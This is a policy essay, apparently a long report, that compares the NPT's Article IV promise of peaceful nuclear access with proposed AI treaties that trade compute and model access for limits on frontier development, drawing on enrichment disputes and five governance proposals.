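# Guaranteed access to peaceful AI in return for forgoing frontier development: the Article IV model

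## The nuclear promise and its AI counterpart

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under Article IV, states that have given up nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties undertake to help one another use it. Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence copy this arrangement. A state that agreed not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, would receive an access guarantee, which is a treaty promise of AI models, computing power and technical help.

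Article IV is an awkward precedent for AI because some of the civilian technology it concerns, above all uranium enrichment, also brings a state close to a weapon. Governments have argued since the 1960s about whether the article entitles them to that technology. Anyone drafting an AI version would face the same argument, including the question of whether sharing a capability defeats the aim of limiting it.

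### Who gave up what

The NPT divides its 191 parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all tested a nuclear device before 1967. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, which are inspections and technical checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

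In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got Article IV and a commitment by all parties, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

A non-nuclear-weapon state makes a definite commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check that it complies, but the benefits it gets in return are much less clearly defined.

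### What Article IV promises

Paragraph 1 of Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of every party to pursue peaceful nuclear energy, from research through to production and use, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), Mark Goodman stresses that this wording recognises a right that states already had as sovereigns, without enlarging it. Goodman writes as a former official of a supplier state, having worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years. The right does not cover anything that Articles I and II prohibit. Goodman adds Article III to the limits, so a programme run in secret also falls outside the right. Paragraph 1 does not mention Article III, but the parties made the connection in the final statement of the 2000 Review Conference, which refers to conformity with Articles I,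 II and III, as Sokolski notes in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010).

The promise is in paragraph 2 of Article IV, where all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. They also have a right to take part in that exchange. Parties "in a position to do so" must also co-operate in further developing peaceful applications, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".

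Paragraph 2 of Article IV would make a weak supply contract. It names no reactor, enrichment plant or fuel, and sets no quantity, price or date. Parties must facilitate exchange, but that does not oblige them to sell anything. Parties in a position to co-operate must do so, yet the paragraph gives no rule for deciding which parties those are.

The negotiators left Article IV vague on purpose. As Goodman recounts, some governments proposed amendments stating a right to fuel-cycle technology and a duty to supply fuel, but none made it into the treaty. The United States also made clear during the talks that the undertaking to facilitate exchanges would not override existing laws, intellectual property rights or export controls, or compel a supplier to provide material or technology. Goodman treats such American statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired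 the negotiating committee, drafted the text together and decided together how to answer other countries' amendments. That makes the statements good evidence of what the drafters meant, but weaker evidence of what the other signatories thought they were getting. The drafters also had an obvious interest in limiting their own obligations.

A loose promise can still deliver a lot. The IAEA's yearly spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, which Goodman estimates is about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968, and more than 30 have it now. Most of the co-operation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies, on terms the supplier accepts.

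After India's 1974 nuclear test, several supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its export guidelines go beyond what the NPT requires and are strictest for enrichment and for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Developing countries often complain that these controls infringe their rights. Goodman finds little empirical evidence for this, but his figures are totals, which can rise even if suppliers refuse to sell the one or two technologies that some buyers most want.

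### The quarrel over enrichment

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons, so disputes over Article IV have mostly been about enrichment.

Iran and many developing states claim a right to the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. They argue that the treaty calls for the "fullest possible exchange" and does not distinguish "sensitive" technologies from others, as it would have if the parties had wanted to withhold enrichment. The non-aligned states were still pressing for the fullest possible exchange at a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to a United Nations summary record. Iran made the broadest version of the claim in May 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026). Its delegate argued that the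 NPT sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment, so that enriching uranium to 60 percent (power reactors commonly run on less than 5) is not in itself a breach, and that the right to peaceful uses is not subject to any conditions.

The point about the ceiling is correct as a reading of the text, but the point about conditions is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, which contains a condition.

Goodman reads the treaty as generally permitting enrichment and reprocessing but guaranteeing neither. The negotiating record supports states that enrich, because the United States told other governments during the talks that enriching uranium and stockpiling the product would be lawful under IAEA safeguards. The Johnson administration repeated this to the US Senate in 1968. Safeguards create a presumption that a programme is peaceful, but a state can forfeit it. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had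 pursued undeclared nuclear activities, and its Board of Governors later found the country in non-compliance. Goodman therefore holds that the legality of an enrichment plant depends on Articles I to III and that a state cannot establish it by appealing to Article IV.

Despite the rhetoric, Iran and Goodman both hold that a state may run an enrichment plant under inspection. They disagree over whether anyone has to help it build one, and over what others may do once the inspectors have lost confidence.

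Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, goes considerably further. He argues that the right in Article IV holds only in conformity with Articles I and II, and that conformity must include Article III because a state that refused safeguards would implicitly violate Article II. Safeguards, in his account, are meant to detect a diversion early enough for others to intervene before there is a bomb. They cannot do this when a state has a fuel-making plant, or a stock of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, because the state can move faster than inspectors can raise the alarm. Sokolski concludes that such activities may not qualify as "peaceful" in the treaty's sense, whatever civilian use their owners intend. As evidence he cites weapons-usable material unaccounted for at Japanese and British plants, and he claims that even at declared fuel-making sites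 the IAEA loses track of many bombs' worth of production each year.

Sokolski also has a precedent. Article V of the same treaty promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for mining and digging canals. A nuclear-weapon state would have supplied the explosion as a service while keeping control of the device. No state ever applied. Cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than was saved by not using conventional explosives, and India's "peaceful" test of 1974 persuaded most suppliers that such explosions were a cover for weapons work. The parties let the promise lapse without amending the treaty. Sokolski thinks they could narrow Article IV the same way, by asking whether fuel-making in a given country brings any real economic benefit and whether inspectors can safeguard it.

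Others share parts of this view. Robert Zarate, in a chapter of the same 2010 volume, counts three qualifications on the "inalienable right". Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni state in the title of a 2025 article that the NPT does not guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel, and Goodman agrees with them on that narrower point.

The negotiators considered enrichment and allowed it under safeguards, which counts against the strict reading. Sokolski in effect answers that they allowed it because they assumed inspection would work, and that this assumption has failed. This is a respectable argument about what the treaty ought to mean now, but it does not describe how governments have read it. Sokolski himself listed Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Africa, Brazil, Iran and the United States as holders of the broad view in 2010. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that states without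 fuel-making plants renounce them in exchange for assured fuel, Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Argentina and Iran were among those unwilling to give up the option, though most of them were not suspected of wanting a bomb soon.

The strict reading still has one advantage for an AI agreement, because a test of whether inspectors could detect misuse in time would keep pace with changing technology, unlike a fixed list of permitted items. However, a recipient could lose its entitlement through no action of its own, merely because inspection methods had not kept up with the technology.

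### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The latest conference took place in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Peaceful uses had usually been the easier part of these meetings. VCDNP's *Why the Promise of Pillar 3 is on Shaky Ground* (2026) introduces an article in which Sanaa Alvira predicted a more contentious round this time, with attacks on civilian nuclear sites among the divisive issues.

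In Main Committee III, which handles peaceful uses, states repeated old arguments. The United Kingdom wanted the final document to reflect its view that the NPT confers no "standalone right" to enrichment or reprocessing. Iran rejected any conditions. Norway, Canada and Japan argued that export controls build trust and so make trade easier, and Canada objected to draft language calling for the elimination of "undue constraints". China wanted excessive and unreasonable restrictions removed.

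Cameroon made the most concrete proposals. It asked that any national or multilateral measure denying or limiting the right be justified under the treaty and reviewed periodically by the parties. It also asked for non-binding guidelines to discourage discriminatory refusals to transfer technology. Either proposal would have moved Article IV slightly away from supplier discretion and towards a duty to give reasons.

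The committee could not agree on recommendations and adopted a purely procedural report, as did the other two main committees (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, then negotiated successive drafts with the parties. The last draft was eight pages long and included a section on peaceful uses, but he never put it to a decision. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), a very important reason was a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran, and Iran refused it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) suggests that other unresolved differences could also have blocked the text. It was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome; the last to reach one was in 2010.

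One dispute at the conference bears on what a state gains by accepting inspection. American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards in 2025 and again in 2026. The first draft noted grave concerns about these attacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the next draft replaced this with a general paragraph against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities that named no country, and Iran protested. Its delegate told Main Committee III that the treaty rests on an assurance that nobody will threaten or target peaceful nuclear activities. Article IV contains no such explicit assurance, but a state deciding whether to accept inspection will surely want to know whether it protects their facilities.

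Goodman had predicted before the conference that only language quoting the treaty "without elaboration" could win consensus on rights of access. Amending the treaty is no easier, since a majority of the parties must ratify any change, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's board. Ambiguities that the negotiators left in the text in 1968 remain, and the drafters of an AI treaty should probably assume that theirs would last as long.

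### How a frontier model is made and used

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets these through training, which involves feeding the model text and other data in small pieces called tokens, having it predict what comes next, and slightly adjusting every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Further training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable results turns the model into a usable assistant. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

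Training and inference both run on specialised chips, which developers install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The chips' processing power is called compute, and the total used in a training run is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token, and inference about two.

Take an illustrative model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

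- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 17 days.
- An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or half a second of one chip's arithmetic.

Training thus takes as much computation as 30 billion such answers. Frontier models take far more computation than this one, but the imbalance between training and answering remains. An exchange is conceivable because of this imbalance, which lets a state make heavy use of a model it lacks the resources to create. However, chips that serve answers can generally train models as well, so a state that receives enough of them to run AI for its whole economy also gains some capacity to train.

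A supplier can share a finished model by hosting it or by handing over the weights. With hosted access, users send requests over a network and get answers back, while the weights stay on the supplier's machines, where the supplier can log the traffic or shut it off. If the supplier hands over the weights, the 100 billion in the example take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without anyone's permission, and the file can be copied and, unlike reactor fuel, is not used up.

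Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, language or field, such as medicine in Swahili, usually using a tiny fraction of the compute of the original training. A supplier can offer it as a service on a model it hosts, but a recipient that holds the weights can do it alone, including for purposes the supplier never approved.

### What an AI clause would have to settle

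A non-frontier state is one that hosts no developer of frontier AI. In the AI exchange, such a state would promise not to develop frontier AI and would accept safeguards. In return, it would receive an access guarantee covering some mix of hosted access, weights, compute, fine-tuning and technical help.

Article IV left three matters open that this exchange cannot leave open for long.

A clause that promised "the fullest possible exchange" of AI would leave unclear what the recipient gets access to. A supplier could claim to meet it by offering a slow chat service, while the recipient could claim a right to the model weights. Both would have a case, much as Iran and the United Kingdom do in their disagreement over uranium enrichment.

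The NPT places the duty to co-operate on parties "in a position to do so", and no one can show that any single state has breached it. AI models mostly belong to private companies, so a frontier state, meaning one that hosts such companies, would have to require them to provide access or buy it itself.

The NPT has no procedure for suspending the benefits of Article IV. When the UN Security Council restricted nuclear co-operation with Iraq, North Korea and Iran, it acted under the UN Charter, and supplier governments have imposed further sanctions on their own authority. A reactor keeps running for months after its fuel supplier stops deliveries, whereas a supplier of hosted AI could cut off a ministry or a hospital within hours. The recipient would therefore want to know beforehand who may make that decision and on what evidence.

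## What the AI treaty proposals offer and ask in return

Five proposals published between 2023 and 2025 combine limits on AI development with some form of access to AI. Two are draft treaties with numbered articles. The other three describe in prose what a treaty or an institution might do, so the obligations they would create are less clear. The five proposals borrow different parts of the nuclear regime and disagree about who has to stop development.

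### Who has to stop

An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would require non-frontier states to abstain from frontier development while companies in the frontier states went on training larger models. A common limit would stop every party at the same point, including the states that are ahead. The phrase "an NPT for AI" could describe either arrangement, which is one reason people confuse them.

An access guarantee means something different under a split rule than under a common limit. Under a split rule, the suppliers' models keep improving, so the gap between what recipients may build and what the frontier states have keeps growing. Each year, recipients have more to ask for and a stronger claim to compensation. Under a common limit, there are no newer frontier models to share or withhold, so access means the use of models that existed when the treaty took effect, the chips to run them on, and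 whatever members can still build below the limit.

None of the five proposals reproduces the NPT's exchange, in which only the states without nuclear weapons agree to forgo them. Two set the same limit for frontier states and all others. Two more let every member develop frontier AI if it regulates the work, so they distinguish members from outsiders rather than frontier states from the rest. The fifth would create an institution to distribute AI and would leave limits to other bodies.

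### Regulation as the price of membership

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at the AI company OpenAI, proposes a coalition built around the United States and its democratic allies, which together control most of the supply chain for AI chips. The title adapts "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations on the promise and dangers of nuclear technology.

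Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would regulate frontier AI developed or deployed on their territory, following a common standard aimed at catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and co-ordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the arrangement. The scheme would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, and no member would have to forgo frontier development. To join, a country with no frontier developers would need to pass a domestic law that restrains almost nobody and give some help with export controls.

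In return, recipients could choose from a menu:

- subsidised access to frontier models already in service
- help with tailoring models to local needs
- dedicated inference capacity
- domestic capacity-building
- cash

O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead in deciding which benefits would attract them. Some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's assistance has fallen short of its aspirations, and China may offer technology on easier terms.

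Under O'Keefe's proposal, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would be "obligated to contribute" to programmes that spread the benefits. This is the strongest obligation to provide benefits in any of the five proposals. But O'Keefe does not explain how to identify those states, how much each would owe or what would happen if one did not pay. He also concedes that arms-control regimes are persistently short of money and that governments may be no more generous this time.

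O'Keefe also warns that if a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received, sharing would undermine the limits it was meant to secure. This applies to any trade of access for restraint. Benefits have to be generous enough to attract members but do no damage if a member defects, and O'Keefe treats designing them as an unsolved problem that may decide whether the scheme is viable. The proposed benefits differ considerably in how easily they can be withdrawn. A supplier can end subsidised access on the day a member defects, but it cannot recover cash already spent or skills already taught. Whether it can withdraw dedicated inference capacity depends largely on whose territory the chips are in.

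A central organisation would inspect members for violations. Members would also assess one another, as countries already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, but admits that excluding China would seriously weaken the agreement if China had its own chip industry.

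Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, works out the role of chips in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He starts with national rules for very large training runs, above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would notify the government beforehand, assess the risks, secure their facilities and submit models to independent tests. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would set common standards and check that countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

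Only a few states would have to take part, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its standing could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield relies on this to deal with violators, who would fall behind until they complied again, when the members could reassess them. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as big chip importers without effective regulation that might resent the terms. China would probably be outside the agency at first, but the agreement would still give it a route to advanced chips, which Belfield contrasts with the American export controls of 2024.

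Belfield compares the Secure Chips Agreement to Article III of the NPT, which bars parties from exporting nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. The comparison is apt, but the agreement has no counterpart to Article IV, which contains whatever the NPT offers would-be buyers. A compliant country may buy chips if it can afford them and find a willing seller. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single frontier training run could need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. For most countries, permission to buy chips would help with running models but hardly at all with making them.

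The help for poorer countries comes under the agency's mandate. Like the IAEA, the agency would have to promote the technology as well as guard against its dangers, and Belfield mentions training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public goods. The mandate would oblige the agency to try to provide this help but would not supply it with chips. Belfield also reports that France's national AI commission recommended a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries and a €500 million fund for public-interest AI. A duty to supply would need figures like these, which the Secure Chips Agreement does not include.

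Belfield accepts that the scheme could face a standard complaint about the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. A country could at least join the first group by regulating properly, whereas no state can become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The same paper also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs and eventually absorb other projects. That would be much closer to the NPT's division, since good regulation alone would no longer be enough for a country to reach the frontier.

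### A limit for everyone

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the earlier of the two draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require every party to prohibit AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. The illustrative model in the previous section, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be at six times the limit. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, and parties would ban human-level AI however little computation it took.

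The treaty would also prohibit deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the cap. On a plain reading, parties would have to give up any larger models they already had and could not supply them to anyone. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Parties could therefore share only models trained with far less computation than GPT-4, which the public was already using when Miotti wrote.

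Under Article VII of the draft, each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. This wording resembles the NPT's disarmament pledge in Article VI more than its promise of exchange in Article IV. A party could breach it only by refusing to collaborate, so every party could comply even if the talks produced nothing. Miotti does not name a supplier. Because the benefits are meant to reach members and non-members alike, they give no state a reason to join.

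Miotti is almost as brief about violators. Parties would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto, and would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could verify compliance. The substantive articles set no penalty and do not bar non-parties from buying chips.

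*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fills in much of what Miotti left for later. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. The agreement would ask a great deal of its members. Like Miotti's proposal, it would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP.

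A run between those two figures would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would first see the code and have access to the data. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list. They could keep training models that predate the agreement, up to 10²³ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

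Each party would also have 120 days to move any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities under inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore keep its own machines, but it would struggle to use them for a prohibited training run.

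Limits on computation alone would not be effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one that originally needed nine times as much computation. Members would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips, and would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research.

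A non-frontier state would have little say in how these terms developed. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can amend the agreement by consensus. Other parties may recommend changes, but the council does not have to adopt them. The NPT's amendment rule is more favorable to smaller members.

In return, members mostly keep abilities they already have. They may own and operate AI chips under supervision and continue using them for existing AI services. The technical body must approve every transfer of chips, with a presumption of approval when both sides are parties to the treaty. Chipmaking equipment has no such presumption, because a state might join, build up an industry and then withdraw. For non-parties, the presumption is denial for both chips and equipment. Scher and colleagues present the freedom to make and hold chips without interference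 from other states as a positive incentive to join.

The exclusion is only partial, because a non-party could still remotely rent monitored chips in member states. But Scher and colleagues note that members could block this, as well as hosted access to models. Under the terms as drafted, a country that wants to use AI but not own data centres would lose fairly little by staying out.

A common limit would also leave members unequal. The ban covers new training, so whoever had already trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP could go on running it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, but only the owners hold the rest. Under a clause on testing, parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. The NPT's 1967 cut-off likewise favoured the states that had already tested nuclear weapons.

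The promise to preserve access to AI's benefits appears in the preamble. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join. In sketching how negotiations might unfold, they also include pooled resources, so that countries could benefit without a full programme of their own. None of this appears in the treaty's articles. The assumption that existing models are safe enough to run is based on the models of August 2025, and Scher and colleagues warn that stronger ones could require controls on use as well as on training. If so, governments could safely share fewer of their models the longer they wait to sign.

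Violators face much harsher consequences than under Miotti's draft. A party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. The council can then order extra monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues describe these actions as a last resort, and also allow them against states that never signed. A state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, but any party may take protective action on credible evidence, and the council reviews it afterwards.

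### An institution to distribute AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describes four institutions. One is a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI, or enable access to it, for societies that the market serves badly.

Ho and colleagues offer two kinds of precedent for the Collaborative. Gavi, the partnership that brings vaccines to poor countries, aims to reach as many people as it can, while the IAEA's fuel bank holds a dangerous material in reserve. They recognise the tension between the two, since general-purpose AI has harmful as well as helpful uses, and this might keep the Collaborative from distributing its systems widely.

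Many of the societies that could gain most from AI lack internet access, computing power and trained people, a problem the draft treaties do not address. A clinic without a reliable connection, for example, could make little use of a frontier model even if it had a right to one. A supplier would therefore have to invest in education, infrastructure and local businesses as well as provide models.

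Recipients would not necessarily give anything up. Ho and colleagues assign safety standards, and possibly monitoring, to a separate organisation, and suggest only more speculatively that access could encourage states to join a system of limits. One advantage of a partnership over a treaty between governments is that it would include the companies that own the models, though companies that join voluntarily can presumably also leave.

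### Permission, intention and duty

A duty to supply would have to specify who owes what to whom, and how much, and let the recipient complain of a breach. The table compares the proposals, with this test in the last row.

| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop frontier AI | Members that regulate it | Countries that meet the agency's standards | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP in new training | Left to other bodies |
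| What members give up | Unregulated frontier AI; some exports to outsiders | Unregulated frontier AI; chip exports to non-compliant states | Systems above the cap, including existing ones | Large training runs, some research, unsupervised chip clusters | Nothing necessarily |
| What members receive | A choice of model access, tailoring, inference capacity, training or cash | Permission to import advanced chips; some help from the agency | A share in benefits meant for the whole world | Supervised chips; easier transfers between members | Advanced AI and help in using it |
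| Who supplies | States that gain most from AI | Chip companies; the agency | Nobody named | Chip companies in member states | A public-private partnership |
| Who is excluded | Non-members, from high-risk models and the means to build them | Non-compliant states, from large chip purchases | Nobody | Non-parties, from buying AI chips but not from renting them | Depends on how it handles dangerous uses |
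| What happens to violators | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software | No advanced chips until they comply | Report to the Security Council; no set penalty | Loss of hardware, sanctions, possibly attack | A matter for a separate body |
| Duty to supply? | In principle, with no amount | No, permission to buy | No, a duty to collaborate | No, permission to own and trade | No, an institution with that purpose |

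Suppose Kenya had joined each arrangement, and an American company then refused to sell it the computing power to run AI in its hospitals. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, Kenya could cite the presumption of approval for chip transfers, but that presumption guides the technical body only once there is a willing seller, so the company's refusal would not breach the agreement. Kenya would be in much the same position under Belfield's scheme, with a finding of compliance to show that the sale was permissible and an agency it could ask for help. Under Miotti's Article VII, it could call for more talks. It could also apply to the Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe, and might well get something, depending on what the partners had contributed.

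Only O'Keefe's proposal would let Kenya argue that somebody owed it a benefit. The United States is surely among the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI, so it would have to contribute. But it could reply that it had already contributed, perhaps in cash or to another country, and the essay doesn't say how to settle the dispute.

Neither of the draft AI treaties offers even as much as Article IV of the NPT, which is itself vague. Both drafts are meant mainly to stop something dangerous, and benefits are secondary.

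A duty to supply would be easier to write into a treaty that sets a common limit on frontier development. The parties could list existing models by name, test them before signing and agree how many chips each member needs to run them. Without that limit, a supplier would be promising access to models that nobody has built or tested. Yet O'Keefe's proposal, which makes the most ambitious promise to share, allows frontier development to continue.

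## How civilian enrichment brings a state close to a bomb

O'Keefe worries that members could leave with what they were given. The same worry about nuclear technology dates back to the 1940s, and it is most acute for uranium enrichment. A state that openly enriches uranium for reactor fuel, under inspection, has already done most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material.

### Most of the work comes first

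Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges, which use the difference in weight to remove uranium-238 a little at a time. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent.

The first stretch of enrichment, from natural uranium to 5 percent, is the longest because it requires removing the most atoms. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove 860 of the uranium-238 atoms, leaving 7 atoms of uranium-235 in a total of 140. (NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) makes the same point with gumballs.) Going from 5 to 20 percent means removing only another 105 atoms, from 20 to 60 percent about 23, and from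 60 to 90 percent about 4.

The count is a slight exaggeration, because a real plant loses some uranium-235 in its waste. Engineers instead use a measure called separative work, which depends on the concentrations going in and coming out and is the same for any type of machine. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a state has done 71 percent of the separative work towards weapons-grade uranium when it reaches 5 percent enrichment, and 97 percent when it reaches 60 percent enrichment. For 20 percent enrichment, the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives about 90 percent, as does the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

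Other published figures differ slightly. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that producing reactor-grade uranium takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and the physicist Rob Goldston estimates that 99 percent of that work has been done for Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. The results depend on how enriched the final product has to be and how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

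Suppose a plant would take 12 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium. The table shows how long the same plant would take if the state already had enough partly enriched uranium to start from.

| Starting material | Usual purpose | Share of the work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | Raw material for enrichment | None | 12 months |
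| About 5% | Power reactors | About 71% | 3½ months |
| About 20% | Research reactors | About 90% | 5 weeks |
| About 60% | Very few civilian uses | 97–99% | 4 to 11 days |

These times are simply fractions of a year. They leave out any delay while the operators rearrange the plant, so they are somewhat too short.

Fuelling power reactors also takes far more enrichment than a small weapons programme does. Holdren estimated that Iran's plants before June 2025 could have met 40 to 67 percent of the yearly needs of its one large power reactor, at Bushehr. (Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr and takes it back after use.) American officials thought the same plants could produce the material for a bomb in about a week. A country that wanted to fuel several reactors would need a much larger plant, so a programme with only commercial aims could give it more military potential than Iran had.

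### Latency and breakout time

Latency is the ability to build a forbidden capability quickly from lawful civilian assets. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, every country that runs a reactor or an enrichment plant has some. Reactors provide latency because some of their uranium fuel turns into plutonium as it burns, and plutonium separated at a reprocessing plant can go into a weapon without any enrichment. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge.

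Breakout time is the time a state would need to turn its lawful assets into the forbidden capability. In the nuclear case, analysts usually count only the time to make enough material for one bomb. The state would still have to build the device. Former American officials thought this would take Iran about a year, though it could do some of the work while making the material.

American negotiators wanted a long breakout time so that other governments could respond before Iran had a bomb. Those governments would have that long to respond, minus the time inspectors take to notice. If breakout takes a year, monthly inspections leave at least 11 months. If it takes a week, a state could finish between two monthly visits, and even daily inspections leave only a few days for governments to agree on what they have seen and what to do. The same calculation would apply to a state that misused AI chips.

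Breakout estimates also assume that a state would use plants the inspectors know about. The US government long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The Arms Control Association doubts that any government would risk war for a single untested bomb. Making several would take longer and give others more chances to notice. A State Department official admitted that the one-year breakout estimate had been useful partly for "selling" the 2015 deal with Iran politically.

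### The warnings of 1946 and 1976

American officials saw the overlap between reactors and bombs before any country had a civilian nuclear industry. In 1946, a group led by Dean Acheson, then at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, produced a plan for international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report held that inspection would not be enough if governments owned the dangerous facilities. It proposed that an international authority own them and leave only the safer activities to states. A government would then have to seize an enrichment plant to misuse it, and nobody could mistake a seizure for routine operation.

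The report had its own weakness, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in *Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976, reprinted in Sokolski's 2010 volume). It relied on the idea that operators could "denature" plutonium, making it unsuitable for weapons but still usable as fuel, which would give the world two or three years' warning. A committee of scientists from the wartime bomb project qualified the claim almost immediately, and even their version was too optimistic.

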